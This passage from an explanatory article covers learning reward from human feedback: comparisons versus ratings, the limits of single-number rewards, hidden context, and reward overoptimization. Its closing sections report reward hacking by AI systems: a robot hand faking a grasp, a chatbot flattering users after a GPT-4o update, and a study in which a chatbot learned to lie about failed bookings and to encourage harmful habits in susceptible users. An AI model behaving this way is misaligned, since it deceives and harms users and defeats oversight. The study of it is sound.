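P(clip 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

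The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 2 gives 88%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often the stronger one wins. Training adjusts the predictor until it gives high probabilities to the choices people made.

Under this formula, a person would almost never pick a clip that is much worse. Real people sometimes press the wrong key, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. With a difference of 5, this lowers the probability of picking the better clip from 99% to 94%, and one careless answer no longer forces a large change in the rewards.

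The agent learns to maximise the predicted reward while people compare new clips of its behaviour. With 700 human comparisons per task, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robotics tasks. The researchers also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no programmed reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed.

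Christiano and colleagues also tested comparisons against scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, and neither was consistently better on Atari. A program supplied both kinds of feedback without mistakes, so the test didn't measure human consistency. It shows that a network can learn more easily from comparisons even when the scores are perfect. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the size of the rewards varied so much in the robotics tasks.

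Comparisons of equal-length clips leave the zero point of the reward undetermined, because adding the same amount to the reward at every moment changes no comparison. Such an addition could, however, create or remove a positive circuit. Christiano and colleagues' agents could not exploit the addition by prolonging or shortening an episode, because the researchers had removed endings that depended on behaviour. They did this for a different reason, to keep the endings from revealing the task.

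### What an order cannot settle

Comparisons do not solve the problem of actions A and B. Suppose each rater repeatedly compares one result of A with one result of B. B wins when it gives the best result and loses when it gives the poor one, so each action wins half the time for both raters, even though their scores imply opposite choices.

The Bradley–Terry model can estimate the distances between results only from how inconsistently people choose between them. If people pick the best result over the middling one 88% of the time, and the middling over the poor one 73% of the time, the fitted gaps are 2 and 1, as in Rater 1's scores of 5, 3 and 2. If the percentages are swapped, the gaps match Rater 2's scores. The model therefore treats a difference that people rarely get wrong as a large one. This assumption is doubtful, since a spelling mistake may be easy to spot but matter very little.

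*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill, 2025) proves a general result of this kind for language models: no algorithm that relies only on ordinal comparisons of responses can systematically find the model people would most prefer. One model might correct a factual error on one prompt, while another improves the style on a different prompt. Comparisons show which response is better on each prompt, but not which improvement is worth more. Whitfill therefore collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for a response. Training that used these judgements did better on benchmarks than training on comparisons alone. Money is an imperfect common scale, though, because a dollar is worth more to some people than to others.

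Comparisons also take a lot of work. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed how quickly different kinds of feedback narrow down the possible reward functions. Each comparison rules out only the functions that rank that pair the wrong way round. Demonstrations left the least uncertainty after five pieces of feedback, but comparisons left the least when feedback was unlimited. The analysis assumes that people always choose correctly.

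Comparing groups of behaviours can get more from each answer. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a display that arranges similar behaviours in a tree, so a user can select whole branches and say which is better. In a test with experts, it collected 86.7% more preferences than showing one pair at a time.

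### Turning live ratings into comparisons

A trainer watching a live agent can judge only one behaviour at a time. Pref-GUIDE, Ji and Chen's method described earlier, works around this by comparing ratings a trainer gave within the same five seconds.

Each five-second window contains ten ratings, which make 45 pairs. If the two ratings in a pair differ by less than 5% of the range, no preference is recorded. A reward predictor then learns from these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model.

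An invented example on GUIDE's scale of −1 to 1 shows why this helps. Early in training, a trainer gives +0.1 for standing still and +0.3 for exploring the maze. Later the trainer expects more, and gives −0.3 for exploring and +0.6 for heading towards the treasure. A predictor that averages the numbers gives exploring 0 and standing still 0.1, so it scores standing still above exploring, which the trainer never did. Comparisons within each period correctly rank heading towards the treasure first, exploring second and standing still third.

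This method records only that one move was better than the other. Unlike the moving average that did badly in Yu and colleagues' test, it does not label the worse of two good moves as bad.

Ji and Chen found that performance dropped if they compared ratings regardless of how far apart in the session people gave them, or if they counted tiny differences as preferences. These tests used the same people's ratings throughout, so they are good evidence that the way a program uses ratings matters. They are weaker evidence that drift explains the whole problem, because two moments that look alike on screen can deserve different ratings, for instance if the agent has already searched the area in one of them.

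The vote that combines GUIDE's 50 trainers also works on pairs of behaviours. The share of votes for each behaviour became the label for a new predictor, so a narrow majority counted for less than a unanimous vote. In the two maze games, this worked better than pooling everyone's data in one model and better than a detailed reward written by experts. In Bowling, pooling did improve on the single-trainer models.

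### Ratings as classes

Another approach keeps the ratings but treats them as classes instead of quantities. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked people to put single clips into classes such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". The method does not require a measure of how much better "good" is than "neutral".

It first rescales the predicted returns of all the clips to run from 0 to 1, then divides that range into one interval per class. The boundaries depend on how often the person uses each class. If someone calls eight clips out of ten "bad", the boundary falls between the eighth and ninth lowest predicted returns. For a more generous rater who calls only three "bad", it falls between the third and fourth. The probability that a clip with predicted return R belongs to the class between boundaries B and B′ is proportional to

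e^(−k(R − B)(R − B′))

where a larger k means less noise in the ratings. Suppose k is 30 and the boundaries are 0, 0.3, 0.8 and 1. A clip with a return of 0.5 then has a 99% chance of being "neutral", while one with a return of exactly 0.3 is equally likely to be "bad" or "neutral".

More rating classes carry more information, but people find them harder to use consistently. When one of the researchers trained a simulated running robot with two to eight classes, three to seven worked better than two or eight. This is only a rough guide, because the test used one expert rater and three runs for each number of classes.

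*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* criticises White's method for pulling the predicted returns of all clips in a class towards the middle of that class. Its own method, R4, draws one attempt from each class, ranks them by predicted return and penalises the predictor if this ranking differs from the order of the classes. R4 needs no boundaries between classes, so a rater can add or merge classes during training. This was useful in the paper's human study, where participants chose to use 4 to 12 classes. R4 learned faster from their ratings than White's method did. The paper also proves that R4 finds exactly the reward functions that fit the ratings, but the proof assumes that the rater has one fixed standard and never makes a mistake, which was not true of Yu's raters.

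### The case for keeping numbers

With a number, a trainer can judge a single action as it happens and also show how good or bad it is. If two clips are both terrible, a comparison shows only which is less terrible, so an agent can't learn from it how far its behavior is from what the person wants.

Comparisons are noisy as well. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had first found one response only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 comparisons. The researchers had also asked how much better the preferred response was, so they then tested their models only on pairs where people had called one response "much better".

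A slider between two behaviours records which one a person prefers and how strongly. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), a robot learned significantly better from a slider than from plain choices, though users found plain choices slightly easier.

### Ratings and comparisons from the same people

The fairest way to test rating against comparing is to have the same people do both. White and colleagues had 20 people each spend 30 minutes rating clips of a simulated robot as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips, with the two tasks in random order. People gave about 14 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute, and found comparing more demanding and more discouraging. Agents trained on the ratings did as well as those trained on the comparisons, or better. But the ratings had only two classes, so the study does not show that people can use a ten-point scale well.

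Two studies from 2026 did not find that rating was faster than comparing. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took 25.3 seconds to rate the beauty of an abstract artwork and 13.9 seconds to compare two. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people were about equally fast at both, although comparing meant reading roughly twice as much. Comparing probably makes the decision easier but gives people more to look at, so it saves time with paintings, which people can take in at a glance, but takes longer with videos, especially when the two are nearly alike.

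People mostly judged more consistently when they compared items than when they scored them. Raters of image captions agreed with one another more when comparing, but among the five art raters, comparing increased agreement for some and reduced it for others.

The most thorough test is *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as brush technique and composition, both by rating them from 1 to 5 and by comparing pairs. Agreement between the experts, measured by Kendall's W from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of 15 combinations of quality and type of painting.

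Each expert made 3,060 comparisons and only 250 ratings, but the advantage of comparisons remained when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgements. Live trainers may not get the same benefit, since they are rarely experts and cannot study two still images side by side.

Comparisons could rank the paintings but could not place them on the 1-to-5 scale, so Zhao and colleagues also used ratings. They took the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points and used the comparisons to order the rest. Two statistical methods then gave nearly identical scores, with an average gap of 0.16. Without the fixed points, the gap grew to 0.28.

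A trainer can also use reference points. The scoring screen in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) shows four earlier attempts beside each new one, with the scores the trainer gave them. The trainer can score the new attempt by comparing it with these, or correct an old score that now looks wrong. In a small trial, about 300 such scores were enough to teach a simulated robot to press a button.

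## What a single number leaves out

The methods in the last section are meant to make people's judgements more consistent. But even if a trainer always gave the same behaviour the same number, the agent could still lack information it needs, because people can give the same number for different reasons.

### One score, many complaints

Suppose a robot carries a full cup of coffee over an open laptop, and the trainer gives −1. The trainer may object to the route, the speed, the tilt of the cup, or the fact that the coffee was someone else's. Each objection calls for a different change in behavior, but the agent receives −1 in every case.

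Even a score on a finer scale can hide what is wrong with an answer. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two written answers, one "redundant but correct" and the other compact but full of typos. A critic might give both 0.8, although the first needs cutting and the second needs proofreading.

Bits measure how far a signal narrows down the possibilities. A choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits, so one press of a two-way button carries at most 1 bit and a five-point rating at most about 2.3. Identifying which of four equally likely complaints the trainer has takes 2 bits, and identifying one of 1,000 takes about 10. The agent can collect these bits over several attempts, for example by taking the same route more slowly and checking whether the trainer still objects. But it has to vary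 its behaviour in the right ways, and the trainer has to keep watching.

Predictable feedback carries less than the maximum. If a fraction p of the signals are positive, each carries on average

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A trainer who praises nine actions in ten therefore supplies about 0.47 bits per press. The figure can be far lower when a task is hard. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, gave a language model one kind of puzzle that it solved only 0.1% of the time before training. At that rate, a right-or-wrong reward carries about 0.01 bits, and the model needs an average of about 1,000 attempts for one success to learn from. A critic who pointed out the mistake could help it after the first attempt.

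### Several aims at once

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues proposed that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In one of their examples, a kitchen robot's only goal is cleanliness, but to achieve it the robot must recognise dirty plates, remember where things go and even encourage young children to make less mess. They treat reward as one number, which they argue can represent a weighted combination of aims and can come from a person, for instance through a thumbs-up or a survey.

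This hypothesis is about which abilities an agent would develop. For human reward, the claim that a single number can express whatever a person wants matters more. Richard Sutton, one of Silver's co-authors, had proposed this earlier as the "reward hypothesis", which is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single-number reward.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that most real tasks involve conflicting aims, and that a weighted sum cannot select some of the possible compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose a person scores three ways of washing up from 0 to 10 for speed and for care. The designer gives speed a weight of w and care a weight of 1 − w.

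| Way of washing up | Speed | Care | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| Careful | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The person prefers the balanced way, because the fast way breaks plates and the careful way takes all evening. But the robot never chooses the balanced way, because it always totals 4, while the fast way totals at least 5 when w is ½ or more and the careful way totals more than 5 when w is less than ½. If the balanced way had earned 6 for each aim, the robot would have chosen it for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

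The example counts against fixed weights, but not against all single-number scores. If the designer used the lower of the two marks as the score, the balanced way would get 4 and the others 0. A trainer who rates the whole job can also consider both aims together and give the balanced way the highest rating. The problem returns when a designer trains a separate reward predictor for each aim and adds the outputs, as Han and colleagues did with helpfulness, safety and hearts.

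Vamplew and colleagues also consider strict priorities, such as "safety first, then speed". If safety comes in whole points and speed runs from 0 to 10, a weight of 11 on safety enforces the priority. If two options can differ in safety by any amount, however small, no weight is large enough, and no other formula that combines safety and speed into a single number works either. In practice a very large weight may come close enough.

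They also argue, more practically, that a robot that has learned speed and care separately can adjust almost immediately when the person decides that care now matters more, while a robot that has stored only the combined number has to learn again.

### Tasks that no reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues asked which tasks a reward can express if it depends only on the current state and action. In one version of the question, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy earns a higher return than every unacceptable one. They proved that some tasks have no such reward. Their simplest example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

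Suppose a robot sets a table in two steps, laying a fork at one place and then at another. It may put the forks on the left or the right, as long as both are on the same side. The reward depends only on the place and the side.

- For left-left to beat left-right, the left side must earn more than the right at the second place.
- For right-right to beat right-left, the right side must earn more than the left at the second place.

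No pair of numbers can satisfy both. Changing the discount factor does not help, because it multiplies both rewards at the second place by the same amount.

Abel and colleagues also drew random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked whether a suitable reward existed for each task. In nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had none, and these became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The problem therefore extends beyond a few contrived cases, although random tasks may not resemble the ones people care about.

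A human trainer could easily handle the forks by looking at both and punishing a mismatch. But a reward predictor like TAMER's cannot learn this rule from the trainer's signals if its only inputs are the place and the side. At the second place, each side earns +1 about half the time and −1 the other half, so the predictor outputs 0 for both. The trainer's numbers were consistent, but they depended on the position of the first fork, which the predictor could not observe. The designer can fix this by including that position in the state.

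Another solution is to use several numbers. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), which extends Abel's work, proves that for any set of policies that involve no randomness, there is a reward with several components that picks out that set. For the forks, two running totals are enough. The first gains 1 for a fork on the left at the first place or on the right at the second, and loses 1 otherwise. The second does the opposite. Both totals end at 0 if the forks match, but one ends at −2 if they don't, so the designer can require matching forks by requiring that neither total end below 0.

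### When a single number is enough

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out exactly what the reward hypothesis requires. It starts from a person's preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over them. A reward that depends only on the latest step, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

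| Condition | What it requires | A judgement that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The person prefers one of any two options or is indifferent | "I can't compare these" |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Preferring A to B survives an equal chance of getting C instead | A limit on average noise |
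| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any risk of injury, however small, for the sake of convenience |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a number from 0 to 1 | Wanting the forks to match |

An ordinary rule can violate the independence condition. Suppose a person wants the cleanest possible floor, as long as a vacuuming robot's average noise is no more than 5. Programme A has a noise level of 5 and cleans 5 square metres a minute. Programme B has a noise level of 6 and cleans 8, so the person chooses A. Now suppose the robot flips a coin each day and, on heads, replaces the chosen programme with a quiet one that has a noise level of 4 and cleans 2. The average noise is 4.5 with A and 5 with B. Both are now acceptable,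 and B cleans more, so the person prefers B.

The forks break the last condition because the first step reverses which second step is preferred. Many human judgements also depend on history. Cobot's users, for example, valued novelty. This failure is the easiest to repair. The first four conditions already guarantee one number for each complete history, so a reward can still be a single number if the agent keeps a record of the relevant past.

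Completeness, the assumption that a person can always compare two options, is more troublesome. The people who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues could say that they were unable to choose, but a trainer with a reward button cannot. Pressing the button commits the trainer to a ranking they may not have, and not pressing it is too ambiguous to show that they have none.

Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists have found many departures from rational choice, but they answer that people can have a consistent goal and still pursue it inconsistently. That is a fair defence of the theorem, which is about goals. It is less helpful when an agent learns from human reward, because the agent can learn about the goal only through the person's judgements.

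### Averaging different people

The predictor that could not observe the first fork averaged two different situations. The same thing happens when a designer pools feedback from several people and leaves out who gave it. Suppose four users all give one answer a 6, while another answer gets 10, 10, 2 and 2. Both average 6, so a reward predictor trained on these numbers gives the same score to an answer that everyone finds acceptable and one that half the users dislike.

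Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. It includes the rater's identity and mood, the instructions they followed, and anything else that influences the feedback but is not an input to the predictor. They show that its effect on the result depends on the kind of feedback.

In one example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Some invented ratings show what happens if 80% of users are in this group.

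| | High-income users (80%) | Low-income users (20%) | Average rating | Share who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with grant information | 4 | 10 | 5.2 | 20% |
| Answer without it | 5 | 1 | 4.2 | 80% |

A predictor that learns the average rating scores the answer with grant information higher, but a Bradley–Terry model trained on comparisons scores it lower, because each comparison has the same weight whether the user cares a little or a lot.

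Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such a model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. They also prove that no method can always recover how responses rank by average rating from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The two rankings agree if the hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every response's rating.

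Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose three raters rank three responses B, A, C and two rank them A, B, C. If a response gets one point for each comparison it wins, B scores 8 and A scores 7. If the two who prefer A falsely rank C above B, B's score falls to 6 and A wins.

This is a limited argument for keeping numbers. An average gives proper weight to the strong feelings of a minority only if one person's 10 means roughly the same as another's, which the last section gave reason to doubt. Raters can also exaggerate their numbers. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

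Their remedy is to predict a range of scores for each response instead of one. They tested it on a set of comparisons in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, but the predictor had no information about which criterion each rater had used. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, a drop that reveals the hidden disagreement between raters.

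The researchers then tested the predictors on "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary predictor trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A predictor that gave each answer a range of scores, and ranked answers by the low end, did so for 13%. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary predictor. Most of the benefit came from using the low end, because a range predictor that used the average scored the harmful answer higher for 32% of the prompts, which was worse than the ordinary predictor. The researchers tested only how the predictors ranked answers and did not use them to train a chatbot.

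### Adding words

A trainer who explains a score removes much of the ambiguity about the coffee cup. Because language models can read explanations, researchers have begun to train them on critiques as well as scores.

Song and colleagues had a language model answer a question, read a critique and try again. Users usually want a good first answer, so the model also had to learn to do without the critique. In one method, training makes the improved second answer more likely as a response to the original question. The strength of the change is

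reward for the second answer − average reward for the first answers

If one first answer in eight is correct and the critique leads to a correct second answer, the second answer's reward minus the average reward for the first answers is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. Subtracting the average for the second answers instead would be a mistake, because if the critiques worked every time, the difference would be 0 and the model would learn nothing. The other method trains the model to predict the critique itself, alongside ordinary training on rewards.

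The table shows results for first answers, without any critique during testing. A language model scored the stories from 1 to 10, and the other figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Before training | Reward only | Reward, with critiques to read | Learning the second answer | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
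| Binary Matrix puzzles | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| Stories (LitBench) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains were large for the logic puzzles and stories but only a few points for mathematics. Critiques generally helped little if the model only read them during training, except on the Binary Matrix puzzles. To check that the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with a sentence that only marked the model's answer as correct or incorrect. Learning from second answers then worked less well.

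However, the critic was another language model, about thirty times the size of the model being trained. Some of the improvement may come from the critic's knowledge, which a person giving feedback might not have. Writing a critique also takes a person much longer than pressing a button.

Luo and colleagues went further and removed the number from training altogether. Their model learns which responses tend to receive which critiques. Afterwards, a user puts the desired critique in front of the question, and the model writes a response that would deserve it:

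P(response, given the critique) ∝ P(response) × P(critique, given the response)

Suppose a model answers correctly 20% of the time, and a critic writes "correct and clear" after 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model follows the formula exactly, asking for that critique raises the share of correct answers to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. On the MATH500 test, the trained model got 68.5% right when the researchers asked for a positive critique and 17.1% when they asked for a negative one.

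After further training on fresh critiques of its own answers, the model averaged 38.7% on five mathematics tests. A model trained on numerical scores from the same critic averaged 38.4%. The critiques therefore worked as well as the scores, but not clearly better, in mathematics, where a single score for correctness already captures most of what matters.

Written feedback also brought new problems. Casual comments, like those of ordinary users, led to accuracy 2.5 points lower than comments in a professional reviewer's style. Asking the model for answers that would earn praise for brevity made its answers shorter and shorter and destabilised training, so Luo and colleagues filtered out those requests. A language model wrote all the comments, including the casual ones, and real users' comments may be harder to learn from.

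Other researchers now use words and numbers together. In a method Microsoft calls Experiential Reinforcement Learning, an agent receives a score and written feedback, reflects on what went wrong and revises its attempt. *More Than a Score* (2026) applies verbal feedback to systems that recommend products or other items.

### Corrections and what they leave open

A person can also correct a robot by pushing its arm. The push conveys a direction as well as disapproval, but it can still be ambiguous. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Any of these could be the reason for the push.

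One proposal is to let the person move the objects instead of pushing the robot. The robot repeats the same motion in a virtual scene while the person rearranges the table until the motion is acceptable. Since the motion stays the same, any change in whether it is acceptable must come from the object that moved. In one test, the robot had to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. No model learned from pushes alone that the laptop mattered. With edits to the scene, one model learned this by using a description of how each object relates to the robot's hand.

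The new signal requires more preparation than a button. Ngui and colleagues had to specify each object's type and properties by hand, and two models that inferred the relations marked too wide an area as off limits. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so the experiment does not show whether other people would know which object to move.

Describing a kind of situation can take less effort than rating each instance of it. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formalises six kinds of feedback, including one in which a person assigns a single number to all states and actions that share certain features. One negative number could then cover every case in which the robot holds a full cup above a laptop, whatever its speed or route.

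Even precise feedback can leave the reward uncertain if the environment never changes. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited feedback in a single environment can still fit more than one reward function. For example, if a laptop and a cup always sit side by side on a table, a robot can learn to avoid that corner of the table without learning which object to avoid, and the mistake appears only when someone moves the laptop.

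## When the agent learns to please the scorer

An agent trained on human reward learns whatever behaviour gets a high reward, and doing the task well is only one way to get it. The agent may exploit errors in the reward predictor, which then predicts a high reward for behaviour no person would approve of. Or it may win a person's real approval by influencing them, for example by hiding a failure or flattering them. The difference matters to a designer because more feedback can correct the predictor's errors but may reinforce flattery. Neither problem requires an intention to cheat, since training makes any behaviour that scored well more likely. Both problems differ from a positive circuit, where every reward may be deserved and the harm comes from adding them up.

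### Picking the luckiest score

Suppose an agent can choose among 100 actions that are all equally good. The reward predictor scores each one with a random error, drawn from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent takes the action with the highest score, which is the one with the largest positive error. On average, that action's score is about 2.5 too high.

| Equally good actions to choose from | Average error in the highest score |
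|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

A designer who tested the predictor on randomly chosen actions would find an average error of 0 and might think it safe to use. The overestimate appears only when actions are selected for their high scores, as they are during training.

The agent loses nothing here, because all the actions are equally good. If their true quality varies too, some of the selection goes into real quality and some into luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for when quality and error both follow bell curves with an average of 0:

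expected true quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If both variances are 1, the best-scoring of 100 actions has a score of about 3.5 but a true quality of only about 1.8. With perfect scores, the agent would have found an action with a quality of 2.5. Still, 1.8 is an improvement, and under these assumptions a higher score always means higher expected quality.

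Quality falls only if the predictor's errors grow as the agent moves away from the behaviour that people judged. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a predictor may learn that length itself is good. Training then pushes the agent towards answers longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps.

### How quality rises and then falls

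Gao and colleagues measured this decline in language models. Human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward predictors on the gold model's choices between pairs of responses. They then optimised a language model against one of these predictors and used the gold model to measure the true quality of its responses.

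They tracked how far the policy had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is 0 if the old and new policies give every response the same probability, and it grows as they come apart. Let d be its square root. The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n, in which the model writes n responses and the predictor picks the one with the highest score. For this method, the measured relation was

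true quality = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how much the predictor's errors lower it. For reinforcement learning, the relation was d(α − β log d). The table applies the best-of-n relation with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Responses to choose from | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 148 | 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

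When the predictor chooses among more than 148 responses, its top choice keeps scoring higher but gets worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 responses, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000. Larger predictors and more comparisons reduced the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the predictors did little better than chance.

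Later work found the same pattern in other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward predictor. Correcting for response length did not fix the problem in these methods. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

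Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of feedback. With M comparisons and an allowed KL divergence of K, the achievable gain in quality is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Once K passes about log M, moving the policy further brings no real improvement and risks exploiting the predictor. Feedback also has steeply diminishing returns. Squaring the number of comparisons, say from 600 to 360,000, doubles log M but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best quality reached followed the predicted curve closely, though a plain logarithm fitted about as well when the labels were noisy and the predictor was small.

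A large model also replaced people in these experiments, so both studies measure the gap between a predictor and the labels it learned from. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, this leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta's heart-emoji experiment, described earlier, had real users. Han and colleagues found that their chatbot had started saying goodbye for no reason. It answered one greeting with "It was nice chatting with you", and when a user typed gibberish, it said "bye" again and again.

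| Weight of the hearts reward | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one in the training data. The predictor learned this association, and the chatbot learned to produce goodbyes. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

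This was only partly a failure of prediction, because users did give more hearts. Some of the increase probably came from the chatbot's more cheerful tone, and the largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Even a perfect predictor of hearts would have rewarded replies that earned them, whether or not those replies were useful.

### A hand in front of the camera

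OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to block the camera's view of the object. From that angle, this looked like a successful grasp, so the people comparing the video clips preferred it.

The reward predictor may have been entirely accurate here about what people would choose. The people misjudged what they saw, and another thousand comparisons from the same camera angle would have reinforced the mistake. The post doesn't say how often this happened, but a single case is enough to show that an agent can learn to look successful even when the predictor makes no errors.

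### The flattering update

Users can also approve of a response they fully understand because it is pleasant to read. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday, 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday the company began to restore the previous version.

In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the flattery to a combination of changes. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The thumbs data probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI published no measurements that separate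 these effects, so user approval probably contributed but has not been shown to be the only cause.

The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and by how much people use the model, so a flattering model was likely to do well. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the model because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

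### Learning whom to mislead

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, examines what a chatbot can learn from training on user feedback. Tests on real people would have been costly and ethically difficult, so the researchers used language models to simulate users. The chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training. The simulated users rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on these, and repeated the process with the new version.

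In one setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

In another experiment, users talked about problems such as gambling or drinking. Some users were susceptible. Their profiles described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they gave high ratings when it encouraged the habit. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage the habit in those users and give the others appropriate advice. Some invented ratings show why this earns the most reward.

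| Chatbot's behaviour | Rating from susceptible users (2%) | Rating from other users (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

To do this, the chatbot needs some way to tell the users apart. When the only difference between the profiles was a favourite colour, it learned to use that. When the profiles were identical, it had to rely on the conversation, and it made more mistakes. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users. With the ratings in the table, encouragement has the higher expected rating whenever the estimated chance that a user is susceptible is above about 55%, so some users who are not susceptible will receive it too.

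Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change after this training. When 2% of the users in training were susceptible, the tests showed no change, probably because nothing in the test questions suggested a susceptible user.

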